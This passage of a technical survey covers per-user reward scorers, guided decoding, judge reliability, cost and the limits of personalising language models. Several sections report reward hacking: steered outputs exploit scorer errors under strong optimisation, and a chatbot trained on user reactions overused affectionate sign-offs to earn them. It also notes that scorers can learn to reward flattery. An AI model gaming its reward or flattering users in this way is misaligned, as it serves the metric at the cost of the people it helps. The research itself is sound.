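Datasets of simulated users are larger and tidier than those of real people. PersonalLLM (Zollo and colleagues, 2025) has about 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, and every simulated user is a random mixture of ten public reward models. Each user's taste is therefore exactly a weighted sum of known scores, the form that many personalised scorers assume. For PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues made 84 simulated users, each with two traits from seven opposing pairs, such as a liking for long or short answers. Success on these users shows that a method can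 recover tastes of the assumed form, but real tastes may differ.

### Predicting a person's next choice

The best personalised method in Cai and colleagues' comparison correctly predicted people's choices on PRISM about 65% of the time, barely more often than one reward model shared by everyone. Nobody knows how high this figure could go, because people don't always make the same choice twice.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test in which the right answer is clearer. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different person, along with about five things that the person wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Each reward model then had to pick the answer that suited the person:

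| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| InternLM2 7B, a general reward model | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Shared reward model, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 58% | 61% |
| VPL, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| PAL, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 49% | 51% |

By default, the models in this benchmark received no information about the user, so the scores mostly show how well a model can do with general judgement alone. Models did quite well this way, partly because the two answers also differed in general quality. Human raters gave the suitable answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. VPL beat the shared reward model on two of the three subjects, but knowledge of individuals may explain little of that lead, since each person had asked only one question.

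Adding a user's past questions to the reward model's input made it less accurate. Reward models are trained on prompts and answers, which doesn't teach them to infer a current need from old questions. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the level without any history, when a separate language model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria for the current question. When the reward models received the person's true criteria, they were almost always right, which suggests that working out what somebody wants is harder than checking an answer against a known list.

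### From prediction to better text

In theory, even modest accuracy should be useful. Suppose a scorer's errors are random, and both the errors and the answers' true value to the user are normally distributed. A scorer that ranks 65% of pairs correctly then has a correlation of 0.45 with the true value, and best-of-N selection achieves 45% of the improvement that a perfect scorer would. At 75% accuracy, it achieves 71%.

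Actual scorers are less dependable because their errors aren't random. A scorer that slightly overrates long answers, for example, will often choose the longest of 16. In *Personalized RewardBench*, six general reward models each chose among 16 answers from a small Qwen2.5 model, and a larger model judged the chosen answers by the users' criteria. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of its selections was 0.26. It was 0.37 when the reward models were instead used to train the small model by reinforcement learning. Ma, Gao and colleagues point out that both figures are higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models, a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

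For guided decoding itself, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports a similarly weak link between a reward model's accuracy and how well the language model it steers can distinguish answers the user prefers from answers the user doesn't. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31. Of two reward models picked at random, the more accurate one is also the better guide only 54% to 66% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model can judge finished answers well and still give misleading scores to unfinished ones.

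Better prediction did lead to better text when the scorer was trained on the kind of answers it later chose among. Ma and colleagues trained the small scorer described earlier on pools of answers from the base model itself. On all nine datasets, it chose answers closer to the user's own writing than any of four general reward models did, though they were more than 200 times larger. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pools did better still. The scorer was trained and mainly tested on the same measure of word overlap, but it also improved results on a second measure that was not used in training. These gains came from selecting complete answers, not from steering single tokens.

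### PReF's test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which people judged answers personalised for them. Each of 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs of answers. The researchers used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's preference weights and the other 15 as the test, though the volunteers didn't know this. Each test pair contained GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a version personalised with the fitted weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

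That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, so PReF probably worked much better for some volunteers than for others. If Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it from each person's own win rate, those rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, compared with the roughly 12 that chance alone would produce.

The result is encouraging, since the features came entirely from simulated users and GPT-4o's ordinary answers already suit most people. But the volunteers never saw answers personalised with somebody else's weights, so some of the 67% may come from changes that nearly everyone liked, as happened in Ma and colleagues' test with swapped users. The volunteers also never saw what GPT-4o would have written if they had told it their preferences. The experiment gives little evidence about steering single tokens, because PReF probably chose among complete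 answers, as it did in the simulated version of this test.

### How far automatic judges agree with people

Human tests are slow and expensive, so most papers let a language model decide whether an answer suits a user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, checked such judges against people. The researchers, from Illinois and Carnegie Mellon, collected facts and preferences about real users from public chat logs. Five recent language models then answered new prompts with and without the relevant details. Three annotators compared the two answers on a scale from 1, a strong preference for the generic answer, to 5, a strong preference for the personalised one. The same five models also acted as judges:

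| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Every automatic judge rated the personalised answers more favourably than the annotators did. Llama's ratings correlated best with the human ratings but were also the most inflated. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

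These correlations are low, but the annotators also agreed only weakly with one another, with a correlation of 0.33. If a fourth annotator agreed with the other three to the same degree, their correlation with the average would be about 0.44, so the best automatic judges were not far behind another human annotator. None of the annotators was the user in question, and it may be hard for anyone else to tell what that user would like.

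Several of the open-weight judges were also biased towards answers that openly mentioned the user's details, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators hardly cared about these mentions. Models that made them more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges. A scorer trained on these judges' labels could learn to favour personal references that don't help the user.

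Other studies found much closer agreement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students made 419 judgments, and the automatic judge matched the majority 90% of the time. The judge in *Personalized RewardBench* agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs. But in both cases the people, like the judge, worked from a written profile or list of criteria rather than from their own taste.

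*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a harder test, with real users of a system that writes personalised research reports. Four automatic judges had to predict which parts of the output these users would like. Even when given information about each user and worked examples, they did no better than always guessing the more common response. Automatic judges can replace people who apply stated criteria, but so far they can't reliably predict what a particular user will like.

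### Preferences that change with the subject

Most scorers in these tests give each person one fixed set of preference weights. Yu and colleagues question this with the example of a user who compared pairs of short texts. For a post about a wedding invitation, the user chose a neutral account of the facts over one that stressed the in-laws' hatred. For a post about an insurance claim, the same user chose a fuller story over a bare statement of the sum demanded. (Yu and colleagues list this user under PRISM, but the texts look like summaries of Reddit posts, which make up their other dataset.)

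Suppose a user's weight for detail is 2 on legal questions and −2 on family matters, and they ask about each equally often. The best single weight is zero, so the scorer gives either answer a 50% chance of being chosen and steers towards neither style. With a separate weight for each subject, it would predict 88% of choices correctly where the two answers differ by one unit of detail. More data from the same user would not improve the single weight, because the user's opposite preferences cancel out.

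A fixed set of weights can still work if the features depend on the prompt. One learned feature might measure detail in answers to legal questions, and another might measure detail in other answers. But the shared network will learn such features only if many people change their preferences in the same way, so it would miss a personal quirk. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, likewise criticise personalised reward models that reduce preferences from different situations to a few fixed principles.

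EXACT, Yu and colleagues' own method, avoids averaging by reusing the descriptions it selected for the most similar past request, but this means it bases each prediction on very little evidence. A PRISM participant has about 27 comparisons spread over five conversations, so a scorer that treated each conversation separately would have about five comparisons for each. Yu and colleagues' example has the same weakness because it contains only one choice per subject. The user may have disliked something else about the rejected texts, or might have chosen differently the next day.

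### Scorers against prompts and past writing

The simplest alternative to fitted weights is to ask people what they want. PRISM participants wrote their own instructions for a language model, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared these with PReF, which used value augmented sampling to steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Answers generated with the participants' instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices from the user and 80.2% after ten.

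This is the strongest published result in favour of a value function over prompting, but the test gave PReF an advantage over the participants' instructions. A language model judged the answers, and PReF had learned its features partly from judgments that language models simulated.

Song and colleagues provide a comparison based on text that users really wrote. They tested PAD, which steers single tokens, against a prompt containing four relevant items from the user's past. Both used Qwen3 8B. The scores measure overlap in single words with what the user wrote:

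| Task | No personalisation | PAD | Past items in the prompt | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.146 | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.218 |
| Titles of scholarly papers | 0.425 | 0.442 | 0.448 | 0.459 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.521 |
| Abstracts | 0.331 | 0.355 | 0.382 | 0.411 |
| Writing on a given topic | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| Product reviews | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.398 | 0.405 |

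PAD improved on the unpersonalised model in all six tasks, but putting the user's past items in the prompt did better on all of them. When a simpler method was used to find those items, PAD beat prompting on two tasks. PAD was designed for written descriptions of a preference, and four of a person's reviews probably convey more about how they write than a description does. Song and colleagues' own steering method, CARD, did beat prompting with past items, but it also trains extra weights for groups of similar users, so its lead is not purely due to steering a frozen model.

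Putting information about the user in a prompt can also do harm. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to a user's profile worked personal details into answers to plain factual questions, such as what a balance sheet shows. A likely cause is that models treat too many details as relevant. Zhang and colleagues' annotators considered about 20% of a user's details relevant to a given prompt, while the language models selected 40% to 60%. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark with human annotations, retrieving content about the user did no better than providing no personal information.

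A style scorer has no personal facts to insert, which is an advantage on factual questions. But with fixed weights it can still personalise inappropriately, because it rewards humour as much in an answer about a balance sheet as anywhere else.

### Choosing among answers for one user

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much a service could gain from knowing its users' tastes. They started with 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two randomly chosen models. From these votes they estimated the value of an answer $y$ by model $m$ to user $u$:

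$$V_u(x,y) = \left(w(x) + \nu_u\right)\cdot\phi(y) - a_u(x)\,L(s) + \delta_m$$

The features $\phi$ include length, tables, emoji and links, as well as model attributes such as whether it reasons before answering. The average user's weights, $w(x)$, vary with the prompt, and $\nu_u$ is the user's own deviation from that average. $L(s)$ is the value lost when a judge gives the answer an accuracy score of $s$, and $a_u(x)$ is how much that loss matters to the user. The last term covers anything else that makes a model popular. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' values determines the probability that the user picks one over the other.

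The estimates suggest that users' tastes differ a lot. A typical user prefers an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. About 46% dislike emoji.

Fradkin and colleagues then drew simulated users from these estimated tastes and predicted how often they would prefer various strategies to a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average among the ten they compared:

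| Strategy | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Ten models answer, and the service picks for the average user | 54% |
| Ten models answer, and the service picks for this user | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Gemini answers ten times, and the service picks for this user | 61% |
| Gemini answers once, with the user's preferences in the prompt | 68% |
| Six models answer with and without the preferences, and the service picks for this user | 77% |

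The prompts in the last two rows contained up to four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers or tables. On the 100 prompts used for these rows, picking among ten models' answers again had a 65% win rate. Stating preferences therefore did about as well as selection, and required generating one answer instead of ten.

Picking among ten Gemini answers, as this study did, is best-of-10 with a frozen base model and a scorer that matches the user's tastes perfectly. The 61% result is therefore a rough ceiling for that kind of selection, and a scorer with fitted weights would do worse. The study did not test token-by-token steering with a value function, which might exceed the ceiling because it can produce answers that the base model would almost never write by itself, as PAD did with humour.

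The 77% result suggests that an operator should combine the two approaches. A prompt changes which answers the model is likely to write, and a scorer can then pick the best of them. Fitted weights are also useful for prompting. When Fradkin and colleagues wrote the instructions from tastes learned through 40 choices, Gemini achieved 63% of the gain it got from perfectly known tastes. A service could learn preferences from choices, as PReF does, and write them into the prompt without steering any tokens.

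The comparison favours prompting in one respect, because a short instruction can name every style feature in the model, such as length or tables, and the instructions came from the simulated users' true weights. A scorer should have its greatest advantage with tastes in style that people can't describe, and the model leaves those out. Simulated users also have tastes for attributes of the language model itself, such as whether it reasons before answering, but only switching to another model can satisfy these. The result for prompting also depends heavily on links, which account for 42% of its gain over an ordinary Gemini answer. The model assigns a broken link the same value as a working one. If links were worth nothing to users, prompting would win 61% and selection among ten models 64%.

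All the figures in the table depend on Fradkin and colleagues' more basic assumption that differences between votes reflect lasting differences between people. Arena links few votes to the same person, and they treated each vote separately. If many of these differences instead reflect one person's changing wishes, as in Yu and colleagues' example, knowing the user is worth less than these predictions suggest. No people judged the selected or personalised answers.

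### Deployed assistants

Commercial assistants personalise mainly by adding text to the model's prompt, as far as their developers have explained. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users write standing instructions, and all three can draw on earlier conversations. Some also have tone settings, such as ChatGPT's preset personalities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed any product that steers a frozen model with a value function fitted to each user. They may have tried it privately, but the public evidence for the method still comes from research prototypes.

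## What the frozen model, strong steering and cost rule out

Guided decoding can only reweight the frozen base model's continuations. If the continuations a user would like are very improbable, the operator has to steer hard, which also magnifies the scorer's mistakes.

### What the base model would almost never write

Suppose that a token has a base probability of 0.0001 and that all the other tokens have equal values. To raise its probability to $p$, its value must exceed theirs by

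$$\Delta V = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p\,(1 - 0.0001)}{(1-p)\,0.0001}$$

| Target probability | Value difference needed, β = 1 | Value difference needed, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.10 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 11.4 | 2.3 |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 9.2 means a person would choose one answer over the other 9,999 times out of 10,000. Few preferences about style are that strong, so the operator would need a larger β. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, two values differ by at most 1, so steering at β = 5 multiplies the token's odds by at most $e^5$, or about 148, and raises its probability to at most about 1.5%.

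Phrases are harder still. Five consecutive tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of one in ten billion, so at β = 1 the phrase would need a total advantage of 23 to reach a probability of 50%.

Most methods also restrict the candidates. PAD considers only the base model's ten most probable tokens, so it can't choose the eleventh at any β. Adding candidates lets steering select less probable tokens, but scorers tend to be least reliable on rare tokens. Suppose the rare tokens have a combined probability of 1%, and the errors in their values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 5, these errors multiply the rare tokens' combined weight by about 23 on average. If the leading tokens' values are accurate, the rare tokens' share grows to about 19%, even though the user doesn't especially like any of them.

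Han and colleagues met this problem when they trained a network to output values for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at once. Rare tokens had little training data, so the network could give them almost arbitrary values. Restricting the choice to the most probable tokens helped a lot. Results were similar with 20 and 2,000 candidates, but worsened with more. Chen and colleagues also found that the number of candidates had very little effect on how well PAD matched preferences. For common qualities such as humour, the top ten tokens usually seem enough.

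A style scorer cannot supply a fact that the base model has never seen, such as the name of a user's dog. Steering can, however, bring out better answers that the base model could already write but seldom does. Han and colleagues tested their dialogue value network on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations about mathematics, the humanities and other subjects. The unsteered model scored 3.38, the steered one 4.29, and a model retrained with DPO 3.91.

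A scorer may also contain information that the base model lacks, which would help it reject wrong candidates. This may account for part of the improvement on mathematics problems described earlier. But the candidates must still include a correct one. A prompt can supply a missing fact directly, because it changes what the base model is likely to write.

### Steering too hard

The standard measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then selected or trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones. The large model's score, which counted as the true reward, first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the true reward followed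 the curve

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

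Random scoring errors alone need not make the true reward fall. If the scorer's output is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores always increases the true reward on average, though by less than the scores increase. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as overrating strange text while scoring ordinary text accurately.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied methods that choose among complete answers from a frozen model. They use "hacking threshold" to mean the point where the true reward starts to fall. They prove that, as selection becomes stronger, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so an operator could find the best setting by a simple search.

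The theorem is too broad as printed, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose a user likes only answers whose scores lie between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance of a liked answer is 45% with one sample, 75% with best-of-4, under 2% with best-of-100 and 63% with best-of-10,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold in the more natural case where the user's liking rises and then falls only once as the score increases.

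HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the threshold, needs a sample of answers with both the scorer's ratings and the true ones. For a personal scorer, the true ratings would have to come from the user. The same paper describes Best-of-Poisson, which gives finer control over steering strength by drawing the number of answers at random around an average that the operator sets. If the scores are evenly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score.

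Over-optimisation also occurs when a scorer steers single tokens. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed it in guided decoding experiments and found that limiting the range of the reward reduced it.

They keep the reward between 0 and a limit $B$, so steering can multiply the odds between two answers by at most $e^{\beta B}$. They prove that the best such reward for the user is $B$ for answers whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 for those below. The best threshold equals the average true reward that the steered model achieves with it.

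In the earlier example of a user who likes brevity, the base model gave long, medium and short answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards were 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta B = 3$, the best threshold is 1.48, so only the short answer gets $B$. This step reward gives an average reward of 1.48, compared with 1.36 from scaling the original rewards to the same range, but it also increases the KL divergence from 0.66 to 1.00. Ordinary steering with the original rewards at β = 1.9 gives an average of 1.55 with a divergence of 0.98. No other reward can do better than the user's own at the same divergence, so the step reward helps only if the operator wants to limit the reward's range.

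In practice, Wang and colleagues smooth the step. When steering with a value network, they estimate each prompt's threshold from ten of the base model's answers. On HH-RLHF prompts, Qwen3-8B earned an average reward of 2.76 without steering. Shaping the reward raised ARGS's average from 3.23 to 3.33 and Controlled Decoding's from 3.09 to 3.23. Across their tests, GPT-4 rated answers steered by shaped rewards at least as good as those steered by unshaped rewards in 59% to 75% of comparisons. They used the β that worked best for the unshaped method, so a bad setting for that method doesn't explain the gains.

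Chen and colleagues also varied β, the steering strength, for PAD. The reward scores rose at first, but beyond a certain strength, helpfulness and harmlessness began to fall. They suggest that strong steering takes the text too far from the base model's knowledge. A user who raises β to get funnier answers could get less useful ones. Vocabulary became slightly more varied as β rose, so a measure of repetition would not have revealed the problem.

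### Scorers fitted to a few choices

A scorer fitted to one person may be easier to over-optimise than one fitted to a crowd, because it has so little data. PReF's volunteers, for example, made 15 comparisons each. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, while more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation.

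Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the base model, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

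$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further steering can't raise this limit and may only exploit the scorer's errors. With $p = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Comparisons | KL divergence at which the limit stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.4 | 1.7σ |
| 2,000 | 6.0 | 3.5σ |
| 300,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to generate up to 300,000 comparisons, then training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

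The table is only a rough guide to personal scorers. The model behind it assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but a real scorer can learn from a user's choice of one short answer that they may like other short answers. Methods with shared features also use other people's comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF predicted choices better than a pooled reward model with fewer than ten answers from a new user. An operator also can't safely carry a KL limit from one method to another, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain.

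Shared features don't remove the danger, because the user's weights still have errors. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance in the base model's answers. If the fitted weights point 45 degrees away from the true ones, steering gives the user 71% of the gain that the true weights would give at the same KL divergence. It also moves the answer as far in a direction the user doesn't care about as in the one they do. A slight unwanted formality that may not matter at low β could spoil the answer at high β.

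The comparisons also cover a limited range. Suppose a user always chose answers of 150 words over answers of 300. A scorer whose reward rises steadily as answers get shorter would rate a ten-word answer even higher, although the user never saw one that short. If that rating is wrong, the operator would find out only after steering hard enough to produce such answers.

No published study appears to have measured how far an operator can steer towards one person's fitted scorer before that person starts to like the answers less. Such a test would need the same people to judge answers at several steering strengths. The closest work is on related problems. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark that tests whether reward models built from few examples are susceptible to known biases. Each of its six parts has 80 examples for fitting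 and 920 for testing, but the parts don't represent individual users.

Feedback that people give in passing can be especially easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love Reactions" from its users. It began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which were common in messages that had received them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and to 2.8% with aggressive training. This experiment changed the model's weights and pooled many users' reactions, but a personal scorer could learn the same kind of shortcut from one user's reactions.

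Swiss-Knife's stability theorem implies that sampling tokens makes the output less sensitive to small scoring errors, but sampling doesn't correct a scorer that consistently favours the wrong thing. It is safer to start with a low β and let the user raise it.

### Moving a scorer to another base model

An operator who replaces the base model would like to keep the users' scorers. Chen and colleagues used one PAD scorer, built from Llama 3, to steer four other models without retraining it:

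| Base model | Helpfulness, unsteered | Helpfulness, PAD | Humour, unsteered | Humour, PAD | PAD's overall win rate (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 1.37 | −0.10 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 1.59 | 1.67 | −0.95 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.59 | 1.97 | 85% |

PAD raised helpfulness on all four models. It raised humour on three, but on Llama 2 Chat the humour score fell from 1.38 to 1.08. GPT-4 still preferred PAD's answers on humour in 56% of comparisons with that model, close to an even split. Llama 2 Chat already scored high on humour, so a scorer that helped a plainer model may have pulled it towards a different, less successful style. But Llama 3 Instruct started even higher and still improved, so a high starting score can't be the whole explanation. An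 operator therefore can't assume that a setting will have the same effect after a change of base model.

Value networks depend more closely on the base model than PAD's scorer does, and even one trained for the new base model may not work. Wang and colleagues trained a Controlled Decoding value network for Llama 3 8B Instruct but found that the method brought no improvement. ARGS, which needs no value network, raised the same model's average reward on HH-RLHF from −0.24 to 1.87.

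A scorer can also be much smaller than the base model. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the value network to steer the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in dialogue. The steered answers beat the unsteered ones in 68% of comparisons, compared with 80% when the value network had 7 billion parameters.

### Vocabularies and commercial interfaces

Moving a scorer to another language model is harder if the two models divide text into different tokens. GenARM multiplies two sets of next-token probabilities, so both models need the same vocabulary. PAD's formula also takes a probability from each model for the same token. But Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 don't share Llama 3's vocabulary, so Chen and colleagues' software must have converted the tokens somehow.

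A value network is more flexible because it assigns one number to a text. The operator can append a candidate token, convert the result back to characters and retokenise it with the scorer's vocabulary. However, some candidates end partway through a word. If the base model splits "Unplug" into "Un" and "plug" while the scorer treats it as one token, the scorer has to score a text ending in "Un", which may have been rare in its training data.

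This flexibility let Han and colleagues steer a model whose weights they didn't have. They asked GPT-3.5 to turn requests for a home into commands for a property search program. They trained a 1-billion-parameter value network on about 8,000 requests and GPT-3.5's responses to predict whether the commands would succeed. OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable next tokens, and the researchers' software picked the one with the highest combined score.

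| Prompt | Success rate, unsteered | Success rate, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the commands | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

One example in the prompt raised the success rate by 45 percentage points, and steering then added another 22. Without the example, steering added only about 10 points. The example probably made correct commands likely enough for the value network to select. The task had a clear measure of success and involved no personal taste, so the result shows that steering through an interface is possible but not that it can personalise a commercial model.

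The test also depended on what OpenAI's interface offered in 2024. Token-by-token steering needs an interface that returns probabilities for several candidates and continues a partly written answer. Because the operator chooses each token outside the provider's system, a 300-token answer could take up to 300 requests. Providers can offer these functions for one model but not another, so an operator has to check what each model currently supports. If the provider changes the model, the expected values may also become inaccurate. Best-of-$N$ avoids these problems because it needs only finished texts.

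### Computing time and memory

Let $m$ be the computation that the base model needs to process one token and $n$ the amount that the scorer needs. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Han and colleagues estimate the total computation as roughly proportional to:

- $T^2 m$ for a retrained model with no scorer
- $T^2 (m + kn)$ for value augmented sampling with $k$ candidates
- $N\,T^2 (m + n)$ for best-of-$N$

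The factor $T^2$ assumes that the models reprocess the whole text at every step. Modern software stores intermediate results to avoid this, which lowers all three totals but leaves their ratios about the same. If the base model and scorer are the same size, value augmented sampling with 20 candidates takes 21 times as much computation as generating text without a scorer. Best-of-128 takes 256 times as much, or about 128 times with a very small reward model.

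The relative cost of steering falls as the base model grows. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the totals compared with unsteered writing are:

| Base model | Scorer | Value augmented sampling, 20 candidates | One-pass scorer, as in GenARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 21 | 2 |
| 7 billion | 1 billion | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 70 billion | 7 billion | 3 | 1.1 |
| 70 billion | 1 billion | 1.3 | 1.01 |

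A one-pass value network would take just as little compute, and Han and colleagues tried to build one. Their best version calculated a token's value as the value of the text so far plus a token-specific adjustment that started at zero, so rare tokens kept adjustments near zero instead of arbitrary ones. It worked much better than their first attempt but not as well as scoring each candidate separately.

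Measured times don't match the formula exactly, because a graphics processor can do many calculations at once. On one A100 processor, value augmented sampling with 20 candidates was about 4.4 times as fast as best-of-128, even excluding the time best-of-128 needs to score its answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests with 7-billion-parameter models, generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS and 87 with CARDS, which repeatedly discards and rewrites segments.

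Chen and colleagues measured PAD on an H100 processor, with an 8-billion-parameter base model and a scorer of the same size:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 120 s | 17 GB |
| PAD, always taking the highest-scoring token | 256 s | 34 GB |
| PAD, drawing tokens at random | 358 s | 34 GB |
| Choosing among ten complete answers | 1,250 s | 34 GB |

PAD therefore took two to three times as long and needed about 17 GB of extra memory, roughly the size of a second 8-billion-parameter model. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, which takes about 140 GB at the same precision, the same scorer would increase memory use by only about 12%. Preference prompting adds some text to process but needs no second model.

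### Serving many users at once

Commercial services save money by processing many users' requests in one batch. All the users can share the frozen base model, but giving each user a separate scorer is difficult. A thousand scorers of 16 GB each would take 16 terabytes, far more than a single processor can hold. Loading a scorer for each request would slow the service down, and batching would lose much of its benefit if the requests needed different scorers.

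Storing a small set of extra weights for each user takes much less space, but the software still has to apply different weights to different texts in the same batch. Preference weights are easier to batch because all users share one network and differ only in a short list of numbers.

Even a shared scorer needs working memory for each conversation. Llama 3 8B stores about 0.13 MB of intermediate results per token, or 0.26 GB for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. A scorer with the same design would need another 0.26 GB per conversation, or 26 GB for 100 simultaneous users. Value augmented sampling with 20 candidates per user would also have to score 2,000 continuations at every step. Consulting the scorer only where the base model is uncertain, as Hu and colleagues do, would reduce this work.

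### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before replying. Han, Xu and Chen and their respective colleagues all tested models that answer directly, and Xu and colleagues left reasoning tasks in mathematics and coding to later work. Zhou and colleagues used Q♯ to steer written solutions to mathematics problems, but towards correct answers rather than personal tastes. Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B can reason before it answers, but their tests measured the quality of its replies, not the effect of steering on its reasoning.

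Personal steering does not suit such models well. A user who likes short, funny replies has no reason to want short, funny reasoning, and a scorer that shortens the reasoning could make the answer wrong. The operator could instead steer only the reply. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token reply, that would be 13% of the text, so steering would also add less computation.

However, the model may already have planned the answer's content and structure during its reasoning. If the plan is a detailed comparison of five products, a scorer that rewards brevity can shorten the wording but may leave the comparison half finished. Stating the preference in the prompt lets the model account for it while planning.

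## Which user preferences should be allowed to steer the model

A scorer can learn a user's liking for flattery as easily as a liking for short answers, so an operator has to decide which preferences may steer the model and how to exclude the rest.

### The case for personalisation and the case for bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that developers have fitted language models to the tastes of very few people. Feedback typically came from fewer than 100 workers following guidelines written by a few researchers, while hundreds of millions of people used the resulting models. Personalisation could serve people whose values, dialects or disabilities the defaults neglect, and give them more control.

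Personalisation could also help users with minority preferences, whom a reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences serves badly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time, and found that a separate reward model for this user captured their preferences.

A personalised model may confirm a user's mistakes, encourage dependence or gather intimate details. If many people hear only views they already hold, society may become more divided. Kirk and colleagues don't assume that a model adapted to someone's reactions will serve interests the person would endorse on reflection.

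Later papers give reasons both for and against personalisation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that it merely replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on recommending films and other products in conversation, objects to uniform safety rules because a horror film harmless to most people may distress someone with a history of trauma. Some users therefore need tighter limits than the default.

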